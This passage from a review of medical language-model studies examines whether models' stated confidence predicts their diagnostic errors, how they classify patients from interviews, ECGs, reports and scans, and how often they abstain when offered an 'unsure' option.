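| GPT-4o | 67 of 71 (94%) | 165 of 166 (99%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 30 of 32 (94%) | 204 of 205 (over 99%) |
| DeepSeek V3 | 33 of 35 (94%) | 199 of 202 (99%) |

For all four systems, high-confidence answers were about as likely to be correct as answers overall. GPT-4o, for example, was correct in 70% of all its answers and 71% of its high-confidence ones.

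Low confidence was more informative but very rare. Across the four systems, 18 of the 28 low-confidence answers were wrong. But the systems made 224 errors in total, so a nurse who checked only the low-confidence answers would have caught 8% of them.

Xu and colleagues found no significant difference between how often DeepSeek V3 reported high confidence in right answers and in wrong ones. They suggested that this model misjudged its confidence less often, but the result does not support that interpretation. If a model is about equally likely to report high confidence whether it is right or wrong, its confidence is little help in telling right answers from wrong ones.

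GPT-4o changed many of its answers when challenged, even though it had stated high confidence in them. When the researchers replied that an answer was incorrect and asked it to try again, it changed 85 of its 237 answers. It had stated low confidence in only five of the 237, so at least 80 of the changed answers had come with high confidence.

The form of the request may also affect the confidence a model reports. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, asked twelve models to divide 100% among four options. GPT-4o's mean confidence was 63%, although it was right 74% of the time. When Bentegeac and colleagues asked for a single number, GPT-4o's typical confidence was at least 90. The two studies also used different questions, so the format may explain only part of the gap.

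Dividing the percentages did not make the models' confidence a much better indicator of errors. Across all twelve models, mean confidence was 76.1% for right answers and 74.4% for wrong ones. Some of the weakest models were among the more confident. Qwen2-7B was right 46% of the time with a mean confidence of about 76%, so a user choosing by stated confidence would have preferred it to GPT-4o.

### Explaining radiology reports

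The same weakness appears when models write free text instead of answering multiple-choice questions. Shin, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, generated 2,000 questions that patients might ask about 200 radiology reports. GPT-4o mini, Grok (version 4-0709) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered each question twice, once with the patient's age, sex, race and insurance and once without. The models rated their confidence from 1 to 10. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the 12,000 answers on a three-point scale, and radiologists checked 1,200 of the grades.

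The correlation between confidence and grade was at most 0.124 for any model, so confidence accounted for at most about 1.5% of the variation in quality. This is partly because the confidence scores hardly varied. Grok gave 69% of its answers a 10, while GPT-4o mini and Claude gave a 9 to 84% and 71% of theirs, respectively. Most answers were also good, which left less variation in quality for any score to predict.

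Among GPT-4o mini's answers with a confidence of 8 or more, 16.1% were inadequate, the same share as among all its answers. The other two models also had nearly the same error rate in their high-confidence answers as overall. Relying only on high-confidence answers would therefore have hardly reduced a patient's chance of getting an inadequate one.

Of the 146 answers with the lowest grade, which meant a clinically significant error, 129 (88%) had a confidence of at least 8. These included all seven of Grok's serious errors, 106 of GPT-4o mini's 113, and 16 of Claude's 26. The reported rates imply that Claude gave a score below 8 to only about 3% of all its answers, so it was considerably more likely to do so when it made a serious error. That signal is too small to show up in an overall correlation, and 26 errors are too few to measure it well.

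### Differences between specialties and question types

A single calibration figure for a model also hides differences between medical subjects. Boie and colleagues asked six models 2,000 examination questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties, and then asked each model to rate its certainty in each answer.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
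| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

The models' average calibration error was 0.041 for questions about skin disease and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were systematically overconfident. The researchers did not control for difficulty, so the specialties with poor calibration may have had harder questions. With 100 questions per specialty, chance also accounts for some of the variation between specialties.

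The newer models' low calibration errors may reflect higher accuracy rather than an ability to recognise mistakes. If a model always reports 95% confidence, its calibration error is 0.35 when it is right 60% of the time and 0.04 when it is right 91% of the time. Only a measure of discrimination, such as the AUROC, would show whether GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 was less confident when wrong.

Testoni and Calixto used 1,810 questions to measure calibration and how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, scored by AUROC. They found that a model can do well on one measure and poorly on the other. Llama 3.2, with three billion parameters, had the best overall AUROC of the seven models they compared in detail but was among the worst calibrated. In obstetrics and gynaecology, it answered only about half the questions correctly, but its confidence separated right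 answers from wrong ones better than that of any other model in the comparison.

They also sorted the questions into six types, including diagnosis, treatment and definitions. On the harder types, models made more errors and their confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Llama3-OpenBioLLM-70B, a version of Llama trained on medical text, was the most accurate model on questions about procedures but had the worst calibration and discrimination. A hospital therefore cannot assume that if a model does well on definitions, its confidence will indicate its errors equally well in diagnosis.

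### Confidence when classifying patients

Few studies test confidence on actual yes-or-no classification of patients. In the wrist X-ray study, Haupt and colleagues found that the converted scores distinguished images with fractures from images without them no better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.52.

In an earlier study, *Position Paper On Diagnostic Uncertainty Estimation from Large Language Models*, Gao, Myers and colleagues (2024) also tested whether models could supply a pre-test probability, which is the estimated probability, before a diagnostic test, that a patient has a disease. They turned the vital signs, laboratory results and nursing assessments of 660 hospital patients into text. Physicians reviewed the charts to establish who had sepsis (43%), an abnormal heart rhythm (16%) or heart failure (11%).

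The researchers asked Mistral-7B and Llama3-70B whether a patient had a disease and read the token probabilities of the two answers. They separately asked the models to state the likelihood of the disease as a percentage. The mean AUROC was 0.50 for the token probabilities and 0.51 for the stated percentages, so both were about as good as chance at distinguishing patients with a disease from patients without it.

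The token probabilities stayed between 0.323 and 0.337. Their calibration error for sepsis was 0.07 for both models. It was low because 43% of the patients had sepsis, which is fairly close to those probabilities, and not because the probabilities distinguished patients with sepsis from those without it. For heart failure, which 11% of patients had, the error was 0.21 for one model and 0.25 for the other. The stated percentages had even larger errors, of 0.59 and 0.77.

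The models did process relevant information about the patients. A conventional classifier trained on the models' internal numerical representations of the records predicted sepsis almost as well as one trained on the raw measurements. However, the token probabilities and stated percentages did not reflect that information.

Both models are now obsolete, and later results on patient records are more mixed. In *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events*, Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026) gave models the notes of intensive-care patients up to a given time. They then asked yes-or-no questions about the rest of the stay, such as whether the patient would need a ventilator, and the models answered with a probability. The events they asked about occurred in about a quarter of cases.

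| Prediction | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.042 | 0.146 | 0.80 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.127 | 0.199 | 0.70 |
| 24.8% for every case | not reported | 0.200 | 0.5 |

GPT-5's probabilities were informative and fairly well calibrated, a much better result than Gao and colleagues obtained in 2024. The open model gpt-oss-120b ranked cases better than chance, but its probabilities were so poorly calibrated that its Brier score was no better than predicting the average rate for every case. The test had only 500 questions, and another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote them and labeled the correct answers using later notes. Many of the questions were about treatments, such as transfusions, so they partly tested whether the model could predict what doctors would do.

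The same model can be better calibrated on one set of patients than on another. *TRIAGE* (2026) tests predictions from patient measurements taken at irregular intervals. It reports a mean calibration error of 0.239 for gpt-oss-120b without special training, nearly twice the value in the intensive-care test.

*Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* (2026) reports a more favourable result for a language model that estimated the risk of a later shortage of blood to the brain in patients with a brain haemorrhage. The model's probabilities were reasonably well calibrated, though somewhat too high in the last of three phases, and its Brier scores were between 0.183 and 0.189. The reported predictive values imply that about 30% of the patients had this complication, so the model did modestly better than giving every patient a 30% risk,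 which would have scored 0.21.

### What examination questions can show

Examination questions are an easy way to test whether a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, because each question has an agreed answer and usually contains the facts needed to reach it. If a model's stated confidence is 90% on every question, there is good reason to doubt the same figure when it diagnoses a patient.

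Good calibration on an examination is much weaker evidence of good calibration on patients. Every examination question has one correct option, so the model never has to judge how common a disease is among the people it assesses. For the 50-year-old woman, a well-calibrated risk of 30% means about 30 of every 100 women given that figure develop diabetes. Checking this requires records of these women's outcomes. Ferreira and Rosa also point out that examination scores provide little evidence about calibration when clinical data are incomplete or contradictory, and that only a minority of the studies they reviewed reported calibration.

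*MedJev* (Lee, Sha and colleagues, 2026) tested one model on both kinds of task in October 2026. The model, also called MedJev, is an adapted version of Qwen3.5-9B that returns a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text. Its confidence looked dependable on four sets of examination questions and diagnostic cases, with reported calibration errors between 0.028 and 0.063. Its accuracy was 72% to 80% on three of the four sets.

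The researchers then had MedJev predict whether patients would die in hospital, using records from the first 24 hours of their stay. It ranked the patients very well, with an AUROC of 0.926, but its calibration error was 0.286. Few hospital patients die, so an average error of almost 29 percentage points must come mainly from predicted risks that were far too high. A doctor could have used the model to decide whom to see first, but not to tell a family the chance of death. The AUROC may overstate how well the model ranks patients, because the researchers had adapted the model using clinical notes from the same hospital database.

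Lee and colleagues corrected the probabilities by fitting two parameters using 50 to 200 patients with known outcomes. This lowered the calibration error to as little as 0.007 without changing the ranking of patients. When an outcome is rare, a sample of that size contains few positive cases, so the correction could vary considerably from one sample to the next. A hospital with a different death rate would need to refit it on its own patients.

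## Wrong labels in studies of patient classification

A hospital could correct MedJev's inflated death risks because the model had ranked the patients well. That kind of correction can't help if a model's yes-or-no answer is unrelated to the patient. Researchers have found such answers when giving language models real interviews and medical images, and the models sometimes reported the highest level of certainty they could.

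### Opposite errors on the same interviews

Besides the autism and aphasia transcripts described earlier, Lin and colleagues used 189 interviews in which a simulated interviewer asked people about their lives and emotions. Of those interviewed, 56 had depression or a related condition and 133 were controls. The study appeared in October 2025 and tested GPT-4, GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all of which have since been replaced.

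The researchers obtained labels in two ways. For direct diagnosis, they uploaded the transcripts and asked the chatbot to classify every participant in each of five rounds. For code generation, the chatbot wrote a classification program, which learned from four-fifths of the transcripts and their diagnoses. The researchers tested the program on the remaining fifth, rotating the groups until they had tested it on every transcript. They tried both methods with and without a clinical checklist.

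The table shows the direct labels for depression without the checklist. The last column is the positive likelihood ratio, where 1 means that a yes does not change the probability of depression.

| Model | Sensitivity | Specificity | Likelihood ratio of a yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 94% | 8% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 41% | 71% | 1.4 |
| o3 | 27% | 70% | 0.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% | 70% | 1.0 |

GPT-4 labelled nearly everyone depressed, including, on average, 53 of the 56 patients and 122 of the 133 controls. If it were used for screening, almost everyone would be referred for further assessment. GPT-4o missed about 33 of the patients and labelled about 38 of the controls depressed, so screening with it would send most people with depression home.

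Despite these opposite errors, neither model's labels were very informative. About 30% of GPT-4's yes labels were correct, and 30% of the participants had depression, so a program that labelled a random 94% of people yes would have done about as well. GPT-4o did slightly better on average, but its sensitivity had a standard deviation of 35 percentage points across the five rounds, so whether it labelled a given person depressed could depend heavily on the round.

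A model's tendency to answer yes or no also changed with the condition. On the autism transcripts, GPT-4o had a sensitivity of 77% and a specificity of 16%, so it wrongly identified most people without autism as having it.

Some of these failures are not apparent from accuracy alone. With the depression checklist, GPT-4o was right for 70.9% of participants, which the paper's abstract calls high, but answering no for everyone would have been right for 70.4%. The paper also lists a sensitivity of 43% and a specificity of 100% for this test, but those two values would give an accuracy of 83%. Its other figures imply that GPT-4o identified only about 4% of the patients. With the autism checklist, o3 had an accuracy of 43.6% and a specificity of zero, which is consistent with labelling all 78 participants autistic.

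The transcripts did contain useful evidence. Lin and colleagues cite two earlier classifiers that were trained for this task on the same collection of interviews and found 83% and 89% of the people with depression.

### Labels unrelated to the patient

In many rounds, the direct labels or checklist ratings followed a numerical pattern, such as 3, 2, 1, 0 repeated down the list of participants. When the models labelled depression without the checklist, Lin and colleagues found such patterns in four of GPT-4o's five rounds, two of GPT-4's and one of Gemini's. They found none in o3's rounds, but its labels were still no better than chance, so a model may not have used the transcripts even when its labels show no visible pattern.

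Part of the problem may have been that the researchers sent all the participants in a single file, which for aphasia meant speech samples from 1,067 people. A chatbot can generate a list of the right length without using the transcripts, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that sending one person at a time might have worked better. Their results are therefore weak evidence about what these models would do with a single patient's transcript.

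Also, when a chatbot replied that it could not do the task and asked to run code, the researchers told it to rely on its existing knowledge. Some chatbots refused to diagnose, and the labels they gave when pressed were inaccurate. In those cases, a doctor who accepted the first reply would have received no label, which is safer than a random one.

The study shows that the models gave labels without a basis, but it does not show that they stated high confidence in those labels, because nobody asked them how confident they were.

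The programs the chatbots wrote made errors that are easier to explain. Most of them classified people by how often they used particular words. This worked fairly well for aphasia, where o3's program had a sensitivity of 79% and a specificity of 92%. But the programs often classified controls as having aphasia who repeated themselves or used filler words slightly more than usual. Filler words and broken sentences also led the GPT models' programs to classify controls as autistic. Claude's program mostly made the opposite error and missed people with autism.

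For depression, the programs missed people who laughed or made cheerful remarks, such as "I am pretty happy with the level of education I've gotten." Without the checklist, between 78% and 97% of the missed cases contained laughter, depending on the chatbot. These percentages cover only misclassified people, so laughter would not explain the errors if correctly classified people laughed just as often. The findings also come from simple word-based programs, so they do not show that GPT-4o treats laughter as a sign of good mental health.

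### High confidence in repeated errors

*Automated identification of incidental hepatic steatosis on Emergency Department imaging* (Vong, Rizer and colleagues, 2025) tested 2023 and 2024 versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o on 200 written reports of abdominal CT scans. Half of the reports described fatty liver, according to physicians who reviewed them. The models judged each report ten times, each time giving a 1 or 0 for fatty liver, a confidence rating from 1 to 4, and an explanation.

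| Model | Wrong answers out of 2,000 | Mean confidence, all answers | Mean confidence, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 76 (3.8%) | 2.9 | 3 |
| GPT-4 | 34 (1.7%) | 3.9 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 25 (1.3%) | 4.0 | 4 |

These models were far more accurate than those that classified the interviews, but they had an easier task. A radiologist had already interpreted each scan, and the models only had to work out whether the report described fatty liver.

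GPT-4o gave the maximum confidence to all its wrong answers. Vong and colleagues conclude that confidence did not correlate with accuracy, but GPT-4 may be an exception in their data. Its wrong answers all had a confidence of 3, while its average confidence across all answers was 3.9. If it used only scores of 3 and 4, about 200 of its 2,000 answers had a 3, and a doctor who rechecked those would have found all 34 errors.

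That possible warning signal is based on very few patients. GPT-4 made its 34 errors by repeatedly misreading only four reports. GPT-3.5's errors came from eight reports and GPT-4o's from three. With the temperature set to zero, agreement between runs did not indicate that an answer was right.

All the errors by GPT-4 and GPT-4o were missed cases, which Vong and colleagues trace to reports of fat in or near one part of the liver. GPT-3.5's errors were mostly false alarms. In one report, a missing punctuation mark joined a description of another liver finding to the mention of fatty liver, and GPT-3.5 considered only the other finding. The physicians who set the reference standard had a mean confidence of 3.3, lower than the confidence GPT-4 and GPT-4o reported.

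### Fewer missed cases through caution

A much newer model also reported similar confidence in its right and wrong answers. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction*, the brain haemorrhage study mentioned earlier, tested GPT-5.5 Thinking in May 2026 on the records of 216 patients. The model rated each patient's risk of a later shortage of blood to the brain as low, moderate or high, using data from the first day and then adding data from the third and fifth. It also gave the risk as a percentage, along with its confidence in that estimate. This is a forecast rather than a yes-or-no diagnosis, but a low rating can reassure a doctor just as a "no" can.

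*Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* reports that the model's mean confidence was about 74 when it was right and 73 when it was wrong. Predictions with a confidence of at least 75 were wrong less often than the others, but about a quarter were still wrong. When the researchers repeated the test on 20 patients, the model's risk estimates hardly changed, but its confidence ratings were less consistent.

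Nazzal got a better result in August 2026 with gpt-4.1-nano, a smaller and older model. In the invented cases of cognitive decline and depression, its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.876. Much of the difference may come from the cases. Nazzal designed them to vary in how strongly they supported a diagnosis, whereas nobody could be sure on the first day which haemorrhage patients would develop the complication. In Nazzal's exploratory comparison of GPT models, newer or supposedly stronger models were not necessarily better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

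GPT-5.5 Thinking did better than two intensive-care specialists on one measure of safety, as it was less likely to rate patients as low-risk when they went on to develop the complication. The table shows how many of the 60 affected patients each rated low-risk.

| Data available | GPT-5.5 Thinking | Clinician 1 | Clinician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 7 | 9 | 14 |
| Days 1 and 3 | 3 | 7 | 12 |
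| Days 1, 3 and 5 | 2 | 9 | 10 |

The model achieved this by giving low-risk ratings less often, in about 22% of evaluations compared with about 40% for the clinicians. Among patients who stayed free of the complication, it gave a low-risk rating in 30.5% of evaluations, compared with about 53% for the clinicians. Following the model instead of the clinicians would therefore withhold reassurance in about 22 more of every 100 such evaluations, which could lead to more scans and closer monitoring.

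The model ranked patients by risk no better than the clinicians did, with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.75 compared with their 0.71 to 0.76. The fall from seven falsely reassured patients to two may also overstate how much the extra data helped the model. By the fifth day, doctors had already documented the complication in 16 of the 60 patients, so the later records may have contained signs of the event the model was supposed to predict.

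### "Definite" heart attacks

Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Diagnostic Performance of a Multimodal Large Language Model*, tested GPT-4o (the November 2024 version) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (May 2025) on images of 928 electrocardiograms from a Pakistani dataset, 239 of them from patients having a heart attack. The models rated the likelihood of a heart attack as "definitely not", "unlikely", "possible", "probable" or "definite", so the label itself expressed certainty. The prompt defined "definite" as conclusive evidence and included no option to abstain.

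The researchers chose the cut-off with the best combined sensitivity and specificity. For both models this was "definite", so only that answer counted as a yes.

| Model | "Definite" with a heart attack | "Definite" without one | Share of "definite" answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87 of 239 (36%) | 164 of 689 (24%) | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 232 of 239 (97%) | 646 of 689 (94%) | 26% |

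Every false alarm in this table is a confident misclassification, because the model chose the strongest wording available. Gemini answered "definite" for almost everyone, and its yes was barely more informative than knowing that 26% of the recordings showed a heart attack. GPT-4o answered "definite" much less often but was still wrong in about two-thirds of those cases.

Gemini labeled all but 43 of the 689 recordings without a current heart attack as "definite" heart attacks. Some of these false alarms are understandable, because 172 of the recordings came from people with a previous heart attack and 233 showed abnormal heartbeats, which can make an electrocardiogram harder to interpret. The other 284 came from healthy people. Even if all 43 exceptions were healthy people, Gemini must have labeled at least 241 of the 284 healthy recordings as definite heart attacks.

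Two clinicians also reviewed a sample of the explanations. They judged 23 of GPT-4o's 40 explanations and 20 of Gemini's 37 completely wrong. The sample deliberately included many misclassified recordings, so these shares do not apply to the models' answers as a whole.

ECG Buddy, a program built for reading electrocardiograms, had a sensitivity and specificity of about 97% on the same images, so a lack of evidence in the images does not explain the poor results. The paper lists ARPI, which makes ECG Buddy, among its authors' affiliations, so an independent comparison would be useful.

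### Appendicitis in a newer model

*Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 and other models on 202 children, 86 of whom had appendicitis. Claude identified 50 of the 86 and missed the other 36. It also wrongly diagnosed appendicitis in 26 of the 116 children without it, giving a sensitivity of 58% and a specificity of 78%. A yes from Claude multiplied the odds of appendicitis by about 2.6, so its labels were more informative than those in the depression study.

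OASST-Pythia-12b, a much older open model, answered yes for all but one of the children with appendicitis and for 113 of the 116 without it. The required format allowed only a yes or no.

The paper's own system, which combines a language model with a conventional classifier, missed two cases and raised 28 false alarms. It found 34 more children with appendicitis than Claude did, with nearly the same number of false alarms. The information needed to find them was apparently in the data, but Claude did not fully use it when answering directly.

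### Strokes on brain scans

*Chatting Ain't Diagnosing* (Hong, Matalia and Toma, March 2026) reports how Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick read a single CT image of the brain. The image showed an ischaemic stroke, caused by a blocked artery, on the left side.

*Not All AI is Built to Diagnose* (Campo, 2026), an article from the researchers' university, reports that four models identified the stroke, while one diagnosed a haemorrhage on the opposite side. That error could be dangerous because drugs that dissolve a clot can make bleeding worse. The four correct models disagreed about when the stroke had begun and which other areas it affected. When the researchers had the models grade one another's answers, one called the damage old and gave the others lower marks for calling it recent.

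The article gives an error rate of 20%, based on one wrong answer out of five on one image. Even if the five answers were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 70%. The experiment shows that a 2025 model could make a basic error on a clear scan, but not how often this happens. Toma remarks in Campo's article that language models give explanations that sound authoritative even when the interpretation is wrong. The remark concerns their wording, and the article reports no confidence ratings that could test it.

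A larger test gave much better results. *Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence-based large language models in acute ischemic stroke detection* (Şalbaş, Yoğurtçu and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on MRI images from 58 patients with a stroke and 62 people with normal scans. ChatGPT 5.2 missed one stroke and wrongly reported four, while Claude 4.5 Opus missed three and wrongly reported twelve. Claude also identified the affected artery's territory in only 62% of the stroke patients, compared with 93% for ChatGPT, so a model could correctly detect a stroke but give the wrong location.

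These results probably overstate performance in a hospital. The researchers selected one slice per patient from a type of MRI that shows fresh strokes clearly, and all the controls had normal scans. A radiologist has to search a full set of slices and distinguish strokes from other abnormalities.

Model performance also depends on the disease. Trojachanec Dineva, Andonov and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroVLM-Bench*, compared 20 models on brain scans and found that tumours were the easiest to classify. Strokes were harder, and multiple sclerosis and rare abnormalities remained difficult. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Chat had the best overall diagnostic results. The paper also cites an experiment in which models kept giving the original diagnosis after researchers digitally removed the visible damage from brain scans.

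### Final diagnoses with complete information

Models diagnose better once they have all the relevant facts. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, JAMA Network Open, April 2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4, on 29 teaching cases. In each case, the models first chose the possible causes of the patient's symptoms, known as the differential diagnosis. They then answered questions about tests, the final diagnosis and treatment as they received more information. A model that failed at one stage still received the information for the next.

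Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, the hospital group's announcement of the study, states that all the models gave a correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time. But Becker's Hospital Review's *AI chatbots miss initial diagnoses 80% of the time* reports failure rates below 40% for all models and as low as 9% for the best. By that measure, only the best models were correct about 90% of the time.

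The failure rate for differential diagnosis was often above 80%. Models had to select every correct option, and they failed a question if they missed one or added a wrong one, so the failure rate is not the share of suggested diagnoses that were wrong. On the study's broader accuracy measure, differential diagnosis scored about 21 percentage points below final diagnosis, which is a large gap but much smaller than one would expect from the failure rates.

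Rao and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign that models settle too early on a single answer. That would help explain confident labels based on little evidence, but the failure rate is not enough to confirm it, because a list with too many diagnoses counts as a failure, as does one with too few. The researchers left optional reasoning settings off and did not test doctors on the same questions. The cases were publicly available, so the models may have been trained on them.

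The high scores for final diagnosis are weak evidence of how well a model answers a yes-or-no question at the start of an examination. When a patient arrives with chest pain, the doctor has to consider a heart attack before all the test results are in. A model that names the right disease at the end of a teaching case may still give a wrong label at this early stage.

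## Whether models choose “unsure” when it is offered

The heart attack and appendicitis tests gave models no way to abstain, so they don't show whether the models would have done so if they could. Other researchers have added an option such as "I don't know" and counted how often models choose it. Models chose it anywhere from never to more than nine times in ten, depending on the model, the wording of the option and what the researchers removed from the question. Most of these tests use multiple-choice exam questions rather than yes-or-no questions about a patient.

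### Three ways to test abstention

Suppose an exam question describes a man with constant thirst, frequent urination and a fasting glucose of 210 mg/dL, and lists four possible diagnoses: diabetes mellitus (the right answer), diabetes insipidus (a hormone disorder unrelated to blood sugar), excess calcium in the blood, and compulsive water drinking. A researcher can test whether a model abstains by changing the question in one of three ways.

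| Change to the question | Right response |
|---|---|
| Add "I don't know" and remove nothing | Diabetes mellitus, if the model can work it out |
| Remove the glucose result | Abstain, because thirst and frequent urination fit all four diagnoses |
| Remove "diabetes mellitus" from the options | Reject the three diagnoses that remain |

If the question is complete, abstaining is a good choice only when the model would otherwise have picked a wrong answer. A single "I don't know" doesn't show whether it would have, so the researcher has to ask the same question without that option and compare the results.

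If a researcher removes the glucose result from the case or the right answer from the options, any firm diagnosis is a mistake, so abstention can be scored as correct. The accurate reply is "not enough information" when the glucose result is missing, but "None of the above" when the right answer is missing, because the evidence is still complete.

### Removing a decisive finding

*Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) used the first two changes separately and together. Its benchmark, MedAbstain, contains 1,007 questions from MedQA, a collection based on the US medical licensing examination, and 1,000 from AMBOSS, a private question bank. Each question has four versions: the original, the original with an option to abstain, one with a decisive fact removed, and one with both changes. GPT-4.1-mini selected the fact whose absence would make the right answer hardest to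 reach and rewrote the question without it.

The researchers tested open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and four GPT models, all released in 2024 or 2025. The table shows results for five of the open models, which answered the MedQA questions directly and without worked examples. The two error columns cover the complete questions and are calculated from the reported accuracy and abstention rates.

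| Model | Abstained, complete question | Abstained, fact removed | Wrong, no option to abstain | Wrong, with the option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.2% | 48.9% | 45.7% | 23.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.1% | 21.4% | 38.9% | 32.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.6% | 13.2% | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.7% | 3.6% | 28.9% | 28.7% |
| Phi-4 | 1.3% | 3.3% | 30.9% | 31.8% |

Removing the fact made all five models abstain more often, but only by 1 to 11 percentage points. Qwen2.5-7B abstained on almost half of the incomplete questions, but it also abstained on 38% of the complete ones, so the missing fact explains only a minority of its abstentions.

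Offering "unsure" roughly halved Qwen2.5-7B's errors on complete questions, but also reduced its correct answers from 54% to 38%. If it had abstained equally often at random, it would have got 34% right and 28% wrong. It therefore abstained somewhat more often on questions it would have got wrong, but did only slightly better than random abstention.

Larger models did not reliably abstain more. With the fact removed, abstention among the Qwen2.5 models rose from 9% at 0.5 billion parameters to 49% at 7 billion, then fell to 21% at 14 billion. Among the newer Qwen3 models, the smallest abstained most, at 39%, while the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions abstained in only 13% of cases.

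Including four worked examples with each question made little difference to the average abstention rate, even though "Abstain" was the right answer in about a quarter of the examples available for the incomplete questions. Some models' rates changed a lot, but in opposite directions. With examples, Qwen2.5-7B's abstention rate on incomplete questions fell from 49% to 22%, while Qwen3-8B's rose from 13% to 29%.

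Asking for step-by-step reasoning also had little effect overall. This was a weak test, because the prompt asked the models to explain their reasoning but also to output only the chosen option, so some may have written no reasoning. Turning on Qwen3-14B's built-in reasoning mode lowered its abstention rate on incomplete questions from 28% to 19%.

The instructions probably discouraged abstention too. They stated that one option was correct and directed the models to "make your best effort" to select it, which could reasonably be interpreted as a request to guess.

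Annotators reviewed 49 incomplete questions to check whether the removed facts were decisive. They judged that a clinician should abstain on 38 of them. The Qwen models they examined abstained on only five of those 38, and on two of the 11 questions that a clinician could still answer. GPT-4.1's results also suggest that some questions remained answerable, because on MedQA it still chose the original answer 69% of the time without the removed fact, compared with 82% with it.

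The results for the GPT models are hard to interpret. The reported abstention rate is exactly zero for all four models in every test. But when Machcha and colleagues added the abstention option to MedQA questions with no information missing, GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy fell from 54% to 41%. Either the option led it to choose more wrong diagnoses, or the scoring counted its abstentions as wrong answers.

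### Removing the right answer

CLEAR, the test by Guo and colleagues described earlier, removes the right answer and leaves the case intact. They tested 15 open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, plus GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. The questions came from MedQA, MedMCQA (a set of Indian medical entrance exams), and JAMA's Clinical Challenges, which are difficult cases based on real patients. They used 1,200 questions from each source, or 400 for the two GPT models.

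Each JAMA case offered three wrong answers and one way to abstain, so random guessing would have led to abstention 25% of the time. GPT-5.2 clearly exceeded that rate only when the option was "None of the above", which it chose in just over 50% of the cases. It chose "I don't know" in 25% and "I need assistance" in 20% when those were offered instead. GPT-4o chose "None of the above" in 30% of the cases, and several open models chose it less often than random guessing would have.

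Models abstained less often when the list contained more wrong answers. As the number of wrong answers rose from one to three, GPT-5.2's abstention rate fell three to four times as fast as its accuracy did when the right answer was present. With one wrong answer in the list, the 17 models chose "I need assistance" 36% of the time on average, compared with 50% expected by chance.

Guo and colleagues summarise this reluctance in a measure they call the humility deficit:

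humility deficit = accuracy with the right answer present − abstention rate with it absent

A model with 90% accuracy and a 50% abstention rate has a deficit of 40 percentage points. In several model families the deficit grew with size. The researchers take this to mean that, as models get larger, their ability to answer improves faster than their ability to abstain.

The deficit is a poor guide to which model is safer. A weak model with 30% accuracy and a 20% abstention rate has a deficit of only 10 points, although it is usually wrong on both kinds of question. The deficit also rises whenever accuracy improves and abstention stays the same. Because the accuracy test never includes "None of the above", a model that chose that option whenever it was offered would have no deficit, even if it did so when the list also contained the right answer.

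Guo and colleagues also say GPT-5.2 abstained least often of all the models. Their JAMA results contradict this, at least for "None of the above", which GPT-5.2 chose considerably more often than GPT-4o did.

CLEAR alters questions automatically, so researchers can apply it to any set of multiple-choice questions. The CLEAR paper contrasts this with benchmarks that physicians have validated and annotated, such as MetaMedQA by Griot and colleagues, which are harder to extend. The disadvantage of automation is that nobody checks each altered question.

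*LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) took a similar approach with a benchmark called MedQAbstain. It replaced the right answer with "I abstain" and presented the choice as a safety-critical decision affecting a patient. The leading models tested still rarely abstained, even when they could not see the question and so could not use medical knowledge to find the answer.

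### Newer models and an explicit invitation

Some 2026 models did much better on a similar test. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) altered 300 MedQA questions in two ways. One version replaced the right answer with "None of the other answers is correct". The other removed the description of the patient, leaving only the final question and its options, and added the option "There is not enough information to answer this question". The instructions told the models that such an option might be the best choice.

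| Model | Wrong, right answer removed | Wrong, patient description removed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15.7% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.3% | 17.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 9.3% | 8.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7.7% | 12.7% |

The models Guo and colleagues tested abstained in roughly 78% to 92% of the cases where they should have. The invitation to abstain doesn't alone explain the improvement over GPT-5.2, because Guo and colleagues also told their models when to choose "None of the above". Their models were also newer and mostly ran with high reasoning settings, and MedQA questions are easier than the JAMA cases.

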